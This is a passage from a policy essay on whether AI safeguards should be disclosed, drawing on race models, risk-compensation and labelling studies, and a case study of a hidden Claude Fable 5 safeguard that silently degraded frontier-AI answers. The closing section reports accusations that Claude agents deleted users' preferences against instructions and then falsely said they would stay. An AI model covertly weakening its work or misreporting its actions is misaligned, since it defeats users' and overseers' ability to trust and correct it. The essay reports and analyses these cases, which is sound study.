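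The commenter also made a point that counts against secrecy. Even if most developers hold back, the one that expects the least risk may press ahead, so it helps if developers have similar estimates of the danger. Much safety research brings those estimates closer together by showing how risky systems are and how much each precaution reduces the risk. If only some developers know about a safeguard, their estimates will be further apart.

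### Safeguards that postpone failure

A safeguard could backfire even if no developer responded to it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

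1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to reject.

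The argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that AI has a 20 percent chance of failing in any year without a safeguard and a 10 percent chance with one. A failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, and the damage a failure would do grows by 10 percent a year. If the danger lasts until the first failure, however long that takes, the expected damage is about 1.7 units without the safeguard and 10 units with it, in line with the argument. But if the danger lasts only ten years, the expected damage is 1.2 units without the safeguard and 0.96 with it, because the safeguard raises the chance of avoiding failure altogether from 11 to 35 percent. On these numbers, the safeguard does more harm than good only if the danger lasts 16 years or longer.

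Cappelen and colleagues anticipate this reply, which they call optimism, and describe it as the hope that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control while destruction does not. They add that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, random swings would eventually let the danger get ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but weaker reasons to think that a catastrophe is certain, particularly if people can stop building more powerful systems.

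Another reply is to reduce the damage when the failure comes, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this can help in some cases, but they think it faces the same limits and may itself delay a failure until AI is more powerful. They concede more about handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down, so she may climb higher and still be hurt less.

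The remaining replies concern what happens after the first failure. If terrorists plan to destroy a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village, we should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks are certain to happen anyway, but reply that an early AI disaster might make a later one less likely. The companies' pauses in 2026 give this some support, since they followed incidents far smaller than what Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure. A safeguard that prevented those incidents without anyone noticing would also have removed the warning.

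Hiding the safeguard does not solve the problem in the paper's main argument. Chalk improves a climber's grip whether or not she knows it is on her hands. Secrecy could help with only one mechanism the paper describes, in which AI that seems safe attracts more money and becomes dangerous sooner. For the other mechanisms, if the paper is right, the remedy is to limit how powerful AI becomes.

### What rivals know about each other

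A developer also has to consider what its competitors can do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

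Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last, all teams know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
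| Milder enmity, capability matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind has less reason to gamble. Revealing rivals' capabilities to teams that already know their own can raise or lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind. Disclosure raises the risk in the first row of the table, where close races are the greater danger, and lowers it in the second.

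AI companies publish their models' scores on standard tests, so they are much closer to the last column than the first. They can't easily return to ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

In their model, the team with the highest score wins without fail, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a number they call decisiveness, *m*. In a race between two states, the chance that the first one wins is:

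P = exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels. When *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win the race. When *m* is very large, even the slightest lead is decisive, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In an example with strong enmity, revealing both states' capabilities raises the risk when *m* is above about 6 and lowers it when *m* is below that. When *m* is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. A state gains that much by cutting its safety level by a tenth of the full range.

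Whether disclosure makes AI more dangerous therefore depends partly on how much advantage a small lead gives. If several companies can share a market, a small lead matters little, and publishing capabilities should reduce the risk. But publication could push close rivals into cutting back on safety if the first company to automate its own research would leave the others behind permanently. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can itself be dangerous, because it makes a race seem more decisive than it is.

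The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The example fits the model only loosely, because it concerns how many missiles the two countries built, not how safe they were.

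Both models also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so AI companies can evidently do harm without winning. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's safety to matter as well, both sides spend less on safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, and the risk goes up.

Neither model includes a hidden safeguard, and in both, every competitor knows exactly how much risk a given amount of safety removes. The models therefore can't show directly whether hiding a safeguard from a rival would reduce risk. But announcing a safeguard often reveals a capability. When OpenAI explained why it was restricting Astra's cyber functions, it also told its competitors how strong those functions were. In a close and decisive race, that information could lead rivals to cut safety, even if they cared little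 about the safeguard itself.

Other models of competition assume that everyone knows about the safeguard. In Modeling Cooperation's model, researchers have shared the safety breakthrough with every company. The benefit is most likely to last among companies that care little about safety, because they already operate near the performance limit, while careful companies have more room to speed up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a similar result for states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). If competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may reduce risk less than expected or even increase it. So the restraint that developers showed in 2026 also makes competitors more likely to offset.

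In Jensen and colleagues' model, companies can disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and each knows what the others believe. A company that thinks safety is easy spends less on it than one that thinks it is hard. That company is the closest any of these models comes to a developer that overrates its safeguards. Making computing cheaper for the more cautious company usually improves safety if the two disagree strongly, but often makes a disaster more likely if they disagree only a little. This suggests that helping the more careful competitor is not a reliable substitute for correcting the other's mistake.

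An experiment supports the models' assumption that position in a race affects how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They had far less money and reputation at stake than an AI company would, but their choices suggest that a developer may take more risk because it is losing, even if it hasn't changed its mind about how safe its system is. Hiding a safeguard would not remove that reason for taking risks.

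## How deployers and users respond to announced safeguards

Deployers and users know less than developers about a model's safeguards, so a safeguard is easier to hide from them. A hospital that builds an appointment assistant on another company's model may never have seen the model's test results, and the patients who use the assistant may not know which company made the model. But hiding a safeguard only helps if deployers and users would take less care after learning about it.

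### A rule that lets the developer do less

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that creates a general-purpose AI system and a deployer that adapts it for one field, such as medicine. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both. The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue. The developer chooses how much performance and safety to build in, and the deployer can add more of either. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

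The simplest version leaves out performance. Let β₀ be the system's safety when the developer hands it over, and β₁ the safety of the finished product. Revenue rises in proportion to β₁, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. If the companies share revenue equally and the model's other constants are 1, they earn:

developer: ½β₁ − β₀²

deployer: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5.

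Now suppose the regulator requires deployers to sell products with a safety of at least 0.4, which is less than the companies were already achieving. The developer now knows that the deployer must reach 0.4 even if it has to start from zero. If the developer does no safety work, it gets half the revenue at no cost and earns 0.2 instead of about 0.19. The deployer still makes a small profit after doing all the work, so it stays in the deal, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

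| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the deployer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the deployer will backfire. In their own example, where the companies also bargain over the split, the developer takes 88 percent of the revenue and does half the safety work, but a minimum of 0.49 still lowers safety to 0.49. Their simulations with both performance and safety show the same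 effect, and in some of them the developer works only on performance and leaves safety to the deployer.

Strong rules on both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer, as in the last row of the table. Each would gain if both did more safety work, but without a rule neither can count on the other to do it.

The developer in this model leaves work to another company because that company has to do it, not because the developer feels safer. This is closer to the crowding out that Trammell treats separately from risk compensation. Both companies know the rule and can predict each other's response, so hiding the rule from the public would not prevent the shift. Hiding the product's safety from customers could make matters worse. Revenue depends on safety, presumably because customers will pay for it. If they couldn't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, neither company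 would have a reason to do more than the rules required.

### Deployers who rely on the developer's protection

The same formulas show how a deployer would respond to learning that the developer had built in more protection. If there is no rule, the deployer doesn't offset that protection at all. It adds 0.25 units of safety whatever the developer has done, because each extra unit brings in the same revenue.

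A deployer that only wants to meet a fixed standard, by contrast, adds just enough safety to reach it. If the standard is 0.49 and the developer has contributed 0.1, the deployer adds 0.39. If the developer raises its contribution to 0.2, the deployer cuts its own to 0.29 and the product is no safer than before, so *f* is −1. A deployer that didn't know about the increase would still add 0.39, and the product's safety would be 0.59.

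Hiding the safeguard from the deployer would help in this case, but it would be hard to do. The deployer has to test its product to show that it meets the standard, and those tests could reveal the extra protection. Secrecy can also waste the deployer's effort. A hospital that doesn't know its supplier already filters out wrong drug doses may build a second filter for the same errors, leaving less time to look for errors that neither filter catches.

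Laufer and colleagues derive these responses from assumed costs and revenues, so real deployers may behave differently. Researchers could compare how many hours deployers spend on testing, and how many outputs their staff review, before and after a supplier announces built-in protection. But a supplier may announce a new filter along with a better model, and deployers might then cut back on review because the model makes fewer mistakes. To separate the effect of the announcement from that of the better model, a supplier could give every customer the filter at once but tell a randomly chosen half about it a few months after the rest.

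### Warnings that make everything else look true

Research on users has often studied warnings, which can make people trust whatever lacks one. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began marking some false news stories as disputed by fact-checkers. Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post, so many false stories have no mark. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether readers take the lack of a mark as a sign that a story is true.

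This inference can be rational. Suppose a reader believes that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and mark every false one they find. Out of 100 headlines, the reader expects 50 to be true and unmarked, 25 false and marked, and 25 false and unmarked. An unmarked headline then has a 67 percent chance of being true, up from 50 percent. If fact-checkers examine fewer than half of headlines, the reader will be overconfident. If they examine only a tenth, the correct figure is 53 percent.

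In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw Facebook's warning on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 among participants who saw no warnings. Among those who saw warnings, false headlines averaged 0.187 if marked and 0.229 if unmarked. These effects are small, perhaps because the warning was easy to miss. When Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5 percent answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

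The second experiment used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants learned that fact-checkers had examined three quarters of the headlines, and said which ones they would consider sharing:

| Headlines | No warnings shown | Warnings on 12 of 16 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, with warning | – | 16.1% |
| False, without warning | 29.8% | 36.2% |
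| True, without warning | 40.9% | 44.5% |

By these figures, the warnings reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 29 percent overall. If the sharing rate for unmarked false headlines had stayed at 29.8 percent, the reduction would have been about 34 percent. The offset is therefore small (*f* ≈ −0.16).

It could be larger on a real platform, where warnings cover fewer stories. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, putting warnings on fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase total sharing of false headlines. But the percentages would probably change, because readers who knew that fact-checkers had examined few headlines would have less reason to trust the unmarked ones.

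Another group in the second experiment also saw the word "TRUE" on most of the true headlines. These participants could tell that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines, and they were slightly less willing to share those than people who saw no marks at all. Pennycook and colleagues thus removed the offset by giving readers more information about the safeguard.

### Labels on AI-generated images

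Labels that identify AI-generated images seem to have a similar side effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of which contained images made or altered with AI. For some participants, three of those six images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then judged whether the events in the pictures had happened.

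Either label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabelled images by about 0.02. That increase was statistically significant for genuine photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, although the sample was too small to show that the two effects differed. If ratings rose only for genuine photographs, the labels would have made people more accurate without making them careless. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which labelling some AI content also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

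Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a more harmful effect from labelling AI-generated images. Their 1,354 participants judged true and false claims, some illustrated with AI-generated images and some with images made by people. The labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but also less likely to believe true ones. Participants also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. CISPA, the German research centre where several of the researchers work, reports that the labels made participants worse overall at telling true claims from false ones.

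These participants seem to have misunderstood what the label covered. It identifies how an image was made, but a genuine photograph can still accompany a false claim. The women who ate more after a low-fat yogurt may have made a similar mistake by assuming that low-fat meant low-calorie.

The results support the argument's first premise, because people became more trusting of content that a safeguard seemed to have cleared. They provide less support for secrecy. An AI company can avoid this side effect by removing bad answers silently, since users then can't take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is sound. But a warning works only if people see it. In the second headline experiment, the warnings prevented about six times as much sharing of false headlines as they caused.

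### Stated trust and actual reliance

A company that publicizes a safeguard usually wants to reassure people rather than warn them. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such reassurance by asking 520 people to imagine investing part of an inheritance through an online bank. Most had a robo-advisor, a program that invests on a customer's behalf. Some of them were told nothing about its quality, some read that a reliable agency had certified it for unbiased processes, and others read that a mathematical proof showed it would take their investment preferences into account. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just the cases somebody tests. The remaining participants had a certified human adviser.

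The type of assurance barely affected how much participants trusted the adviser or how much money they gave it, though it did affect how well they thought they understood the adviser. Learning whether the investment had succeeded affected trust much more, which fits the evidence that people judge safety from experience.

The experiment is weak evidence about real investors because the money was imaginary. The abstract also contains an error, since it lists 10,000 euros as the amount participants had to invest but gives a median investment of 65,000 euros with the verified adviser program and 50,000 euros otherwise. The difference between the medians might suggest some extra reliance on the verified program, but Tausch and colleagues present it only as a description of the sample.

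Tausch and colleagues review earlier research on certificates, which has mixed results. In some experiments, labels did not increase trust, while seals on shopping websites did. One proposed explanation is that a certificate can reassure people who doubt a product but does little for people who already trust it. If so, announcing a safeguard should reduce care the least among users who already trust an AI system. Those users may already take too little care, but hiding the safeguard would not make them more careful.

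The wording of a safety claim may matter less than companies suppose. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" did not significantly change people's attitudes or their acceptance of it. It only made people more likely to think the AI cared about their wellbeing. Both words are favourable, so the comparison does not show whether people would have been more careful if they had heard no claim.

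An experiment with AI warning labels provides more evidence on the difference between what people say and what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with and flatter its user. They saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about the effects sycophancy could have.

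The plain AI notice made no detectable difference to what people thought of the chatbot. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced trust in it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made people say they were less likely to use it again. But people felt just as understood and cared for, and the chatbot influenced them as much as before, so a study that measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the warnings worked.

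Labels on written arguments show the same gap. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages were about equally persuasive whether readers believed they came from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or saw no label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, in which labelling an article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

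People may also fail to notice or remember the information on a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph, sometimes with a credit, or a matching AI image, sometimes with a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. Participants remembered poorly where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was artificial. Those who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the image was real.

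The groups in that last comparison were not randomly assigned, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been more inclined to suspect its pictures. Still, the comparison suggests that an announcement can fail to change behaviour, even if beliefs matter, because it doesn't always change what people believe. Many of these participants ended up with the wrong belief despite the label.

These experiments give some reason to think that announcing a safeguard would not make users check AI answers much less carefully. But most of them tested warnings, and people may respond differently to reassurance. Someone who wants to finish a task quickly has more reason to accept a claim that the answers are safe than to heed a warning.

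### Security software

Antivirus software seems a good place to look for risk compensation, because its users often know they have it and can easily take more risks online, such as opening attachments or installing programs they would otherwise avoid. Even a small reward can lead people to take such risks. In *It's All About The Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) offered people money to download and run a program without telling them what it did. The program was harmless, but participants could not know that.

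The researchers raised the payment each week. According to *It's all about the Benjamins*, 22 percent of the people who viewed the task ran the program for one cent, and 43 percent did so for a dollar. Many computer users therefore have the motive and the freedom to take risks, two of the conditions that Hedlund thought necessary for compensation. But the experiment varied the payment, not the protection, so these percentages cannot show whether security software made anyone more willing to run the program.

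Comparing people who have security software with people who don't would not settle the matter either. Those who visit risky websites have more reason to install it, and some people install it only after an infection. The software can also detect infections that would otherwise go unnoticed, which makes infections look more common on protected computers.

The comparison can mislead, as an invented example shows. Without security software, 200 computer users with risky habits would each have a 20 percent chance of a malware infection, and 800 careful users would each have a 2 percent chance. Installing the software halves a user's risk and doesn't change their behaviour. If 90 percent of the risky group and half of the careful group install it, 3.8 percent of protected users get an infection, compared with 2.9 percent of unprotected users. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the software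 had made people reckless.

Researchers could avoid this problem by giving every volunteer the same software and varying at random what they said about it.

### Testing the announcement by itself

A direct test would give people identical AI output, tell only some of them about a safeguard, and record how carefully they checked the output. None of the experiments described here did this with an AI system. Tausch and colleagues came closest, but their participants had no answers to check.

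For example, participants could use an AI research assistant to answer 40 factual questions. The assistant would have a real filter, and everyone would receive the same filtered answers, two of which would still be wrong. Participants would earn money for every correct answer they submitted, but looking up a source would take time. The experimenter would randomly assign them to three groups:

- one that hears nothing about the filter;
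- one that reads a short statement that a filter has removed most errors;
- one that reads the same statement and also learns that about one answer in 20 is still wrong.

Because the filter is real and everyone has it, the experimenter would not have to lie to anyone or leave anyone less protected. The experimenter would mainly measure how many answers people checked and how many errors they submitted. If half the people in the silent group checked a particular answer, the experimenter would need about 385 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 40 percent in the other group.

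Before they began, participants would also estimate how many answers would be wrong, to test whether silence keeps perceived safety low. People in the silent group might assume that the company had a filter and expect about as few errors as everyone else. If people who read only the short statement checked least, while those who also knew the error rate checked as much as the silent group, an accurate figure would protect users as much as secrecy does. If both informed groups checked less than the silent group, the case for secrecy would be stronger, although the people who knew the error rate might have sensibly decided that more checking was not worth their time.

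Estimating *f* would require another group that used the assistant without its filter and knew only that it could make mistakes. Suppose this group received 10 wrong answers and caught half of them, submitting 5. If the filter left two wrong answers and people using it were equally careful, they would catch one and submit one. If people who had heard about the filter caught only a quarter, they would submit 1.5 on average. The filter would then have reduced submitted errors by 3.5 instead of 4, which is an *f* of about −0.13.

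The experiment should also run for several weeks, with new questions in each session. If people in the silent group learned to check less as they used the system, a difference seen on the first day could disappear by the last.

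## AI safeguards applied without telling users

AI companies have already used safeguards that act without notifying the user, though not as an experiment. The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 as the more heavily safeguarded, generally available version of Mythos 5. At release, one of its safeguards was designed to make some answers worse without notifying users.

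### What Anthropic hid

Most of Fable 5's new safeguards were visible to users. Filters screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice.

Anthropic treated requests for help with frontier model development differently. These included requests about designing AI chips or building the systems that train large language models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, copied out the relevant passage of the original system card. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic named three possible methods:

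- changing the prompt before the model processes it;
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which alters a model's behaviour by training only a small part of it.

Press accounts disagree about which safeguards were hidden. Some include the biology, cybersecurity or distillation safeguards, but Anthropic explicitly contrasted those with the hidden one in the card. Gizmodo likewise described a single invisible guardrail.

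Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed but did not tell users when it was operating. The disclosure was easy to miss at first because it was one passage in a 319-page document, but critics found it and bloggers were quoting it within a day.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The share of requests affected within those organisations could be much higher. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguard would affect about 30 percent of their requests. If they used it ten times as much as average, it would affect about 3 percent.

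### The objections and the reversal

Critics objected both to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. According to Fortune (2026), many felt that a tool should either do what it was asked or tell the user it wouldn't. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Making the safeguard visible would not have addressed the objection of Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. He argued, according to a later Fortune (2026) article, that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work itself and let everyone else use it.

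On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. It also apologised, telling Wired it had made "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June it revised the system card. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had reversed the policy within 48 hours.

According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), requests about frontier model development trigger the same kind of fallback as the other filters. Anthropic's own apps show the user which model answered. Companies that build products on Claude through its API receive a refusal with a reason or, if they have arranged for another model to take over, a response that records the switch. These companies can therefore see each intervention, but their customers will find out only if the companies tell them.

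There was little time to see how users reacted to the change, because on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Any change in how people used Claude that month could reflect the suspension, the hidden safeguard or both.

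### Why Anthropic chose secrecy

Anthropic explained its choice in a statement that Willison reproduced on 11 June. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with a filter that wrongly catches very few legitimate requests.

These reasons concern evasion, speed and convenience for legitimate users. Anthropic did not claim that users would become careless if they knew about the safeguard. The safeguard itself was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable protections, although Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

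The company also had a commercial interest. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and one heading in the revised card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". Breunig (2026), who founded an AI company, thinks in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that the safety and commercial motives could both be real, but neither concerns offsetting.

Hiding the safeguard from users helped the developer release its model sooner. This effect is missing from the argument for hidden safeguards, but it matters if faster releases themselves create risk.

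It is unclear how much time Anthropic saved. It promised a visible replacement within a day of the release, which suggests the delay would have been short. But the replacement may have been less precise. In the revised card, Anthropic says it prioritised the robustness and coverage of its filters to launch sooner, and would work on their precision afterwards.

The visible safeguards sometimes blocked harmless requests, and *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes users' complaints about this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust. These are the company's own figures, and they mainly concern cybersecurity and biology.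 If the company is right, visible safeguards can become less disruptive without becoming weaker, so part of the advantage of secrecy was temporary.

### Bad answers with two possible causes

A user who receives a poor answer from an AI system normally assumes that the model made a mistake or that the question was unclear. Anthropic's policy added the possibility that a hidden safeguard was the cause. Dutton, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, wrote on release day that he had tried Fable 5 on a machine-learning project and found it no better than Opus 4.8. Before he read about the hidden safeguard, he had planned to try again the next day in case he was using the model wrongly.

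His project may have had nothing to do with frontier model development, in which case the safeguard probably never touched it. But he had no way to tell. How likely the safeguard was to be responsible depends on how many of a user's requests it affected. Suppose that 10 percent of ordinary answers are disappointing, and that every answer the safeguard alters is disappointing too:

| Share of requests affected | Chance that a disappointing answer came from the safeguard |
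|---|---|
| 0.03% (average across all traffic) | 0.3% |
| 3% (a heavily affected organisation that uses Claude a lot) | 24% |
| 30% (a heavily affected organisation with average use) | 81% |

Nearly all users would have been wrong to blame the safeguard, but a few organisations would usually have been right. Users who did not know which group they were in could not work out how likely the safeguard was to be at fault, and Anthropic could not reassure one group without revealing something about the filter's targets to the other.

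A visible fallback removes this uncertainty if users trust Anthropic's promise that a notice will appear every time. They can then treat a poor answer without a notice as an ordinary error. The lack of a warning on a Facebook headline was less informative, because often nobody had checked the headline.

The hidden safeguard could also have led users to take too little care. It made certain answers less reliable without warning users that those answers needed more checking than usual. An engineer who assumed Claude had done its best might have spent days testing a weak design. The safeguard added a risk for that engineer, and announcing it would have encouraged caution.

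### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI had already faced complaints about switching models during a conversation. In early September 2025, it announced that, whichever model the user had chosen, ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model many of them were attached to, noticed that some replies came from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT switched models for individual messages and would tell users which model was active if they asked.

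OpenAI's routing was less hidden than Anthropic's safeguard, because the company had announced it beforehand and a user could find out by asking whether a particular message had been rerouted. The aims also differed, since OpenAI switched models to give a distressed person a more careful answer, whereas Anthropic deliberately made an answer less useful. Even so, a paying customer who picked one model and got another could reasonably object, especially if the screen didn't show the change.

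In early 2026, users of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's programming model, reported that some of their requests were going to the older GPT-5.2. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI described this as a fallback for requests that its systems flagged as possible cyber misuse, and acknowledged that the systems could flag legitimate security work by mistake. A programmer whose legitimate request was rerouted would get weaker code and, without a notice, might blame the new model. The older model would still answer to the best of its ability, though. Users of Fable 5 had no comparable assurance under its original safeguard, because Anthropic did not say how much worse the altered answers would be.

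### The accusations of November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and announced another limit on AI research in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to the passage Breunig quotes, the company took steps during training to limit the specific skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving language model architecture. Anthropic said it did not alter these abilities while the model was answering users, and that a small set of topics triggered a visible fallback to Opus 5.

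Unlike the June safeguard, a limit set during training is not triggered by particular requests. Fable 5.2 does not produce a stronger answer that a filter then weakens, so Anthropic could not notify users when the limit had affected an answer. It could only describe the limit in general terms, which it did at launch.

Later that month, users began to accuse Claude of secretly sabotaging their work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) collects several of their claims. An artist known as Astropulse said an image model Claude had helped him build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He also said Claude had ignored his instructions and built something different from what it had described.

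This comparison involves only one model built with each assistant, so the difference could come from a poor design choice or bad luck. Repeating the project several times with each assistant, using the same instructions, would show whether Claude reliably did worse. A reliable gap would not show that Anthropic intended it, but it would cast doubt on the company's statement that the training limits did not affect traditional machine-learning research.

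In the most detailed accusation, Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, said that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had deliberately damaged a model for estimating IQ. By his account, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, Claude's helper agents had excluded ethnicity and then skin tone. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. One of its agents then deleted them, although another had said that a human should decide.

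Keeper said that, among members who had described the looks they wanted, about 6.5 percent lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the code also discarded unrelated wishes, such as blue eyes, because they were in the same preference as skin tone.

If these logs are accurate, Claude disobeyed a clear instruction and gave false reports about it. That is a serious failure whatever caused it, but it is not evidence of a secret safeguard. The record of the change lists Opus 5.5 as co-author, so the limits Anthropic had announced for Fable 5.2 do not explain it, and a dating service has little to do with frontier model development. Kozloski also asked Gemini to look specifically for sabotage by Claude, which may have biased it towards interpreting errors as deliberate. The exhibits he published were redacted, and Gemini had summarised the timeline.

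Anthropic denied the accusations. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude makes up its own rules"), which relays a report by TechCrunch, quotes Edwin Arbus of the company's communications team. He said that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work and did not weaken answers about AI research while serving them. He mentioned one exception, a mistake in Fable 5's first two days that the company had quickly corrected. He added that some critics were relying on the outdated Fable 5 system card.

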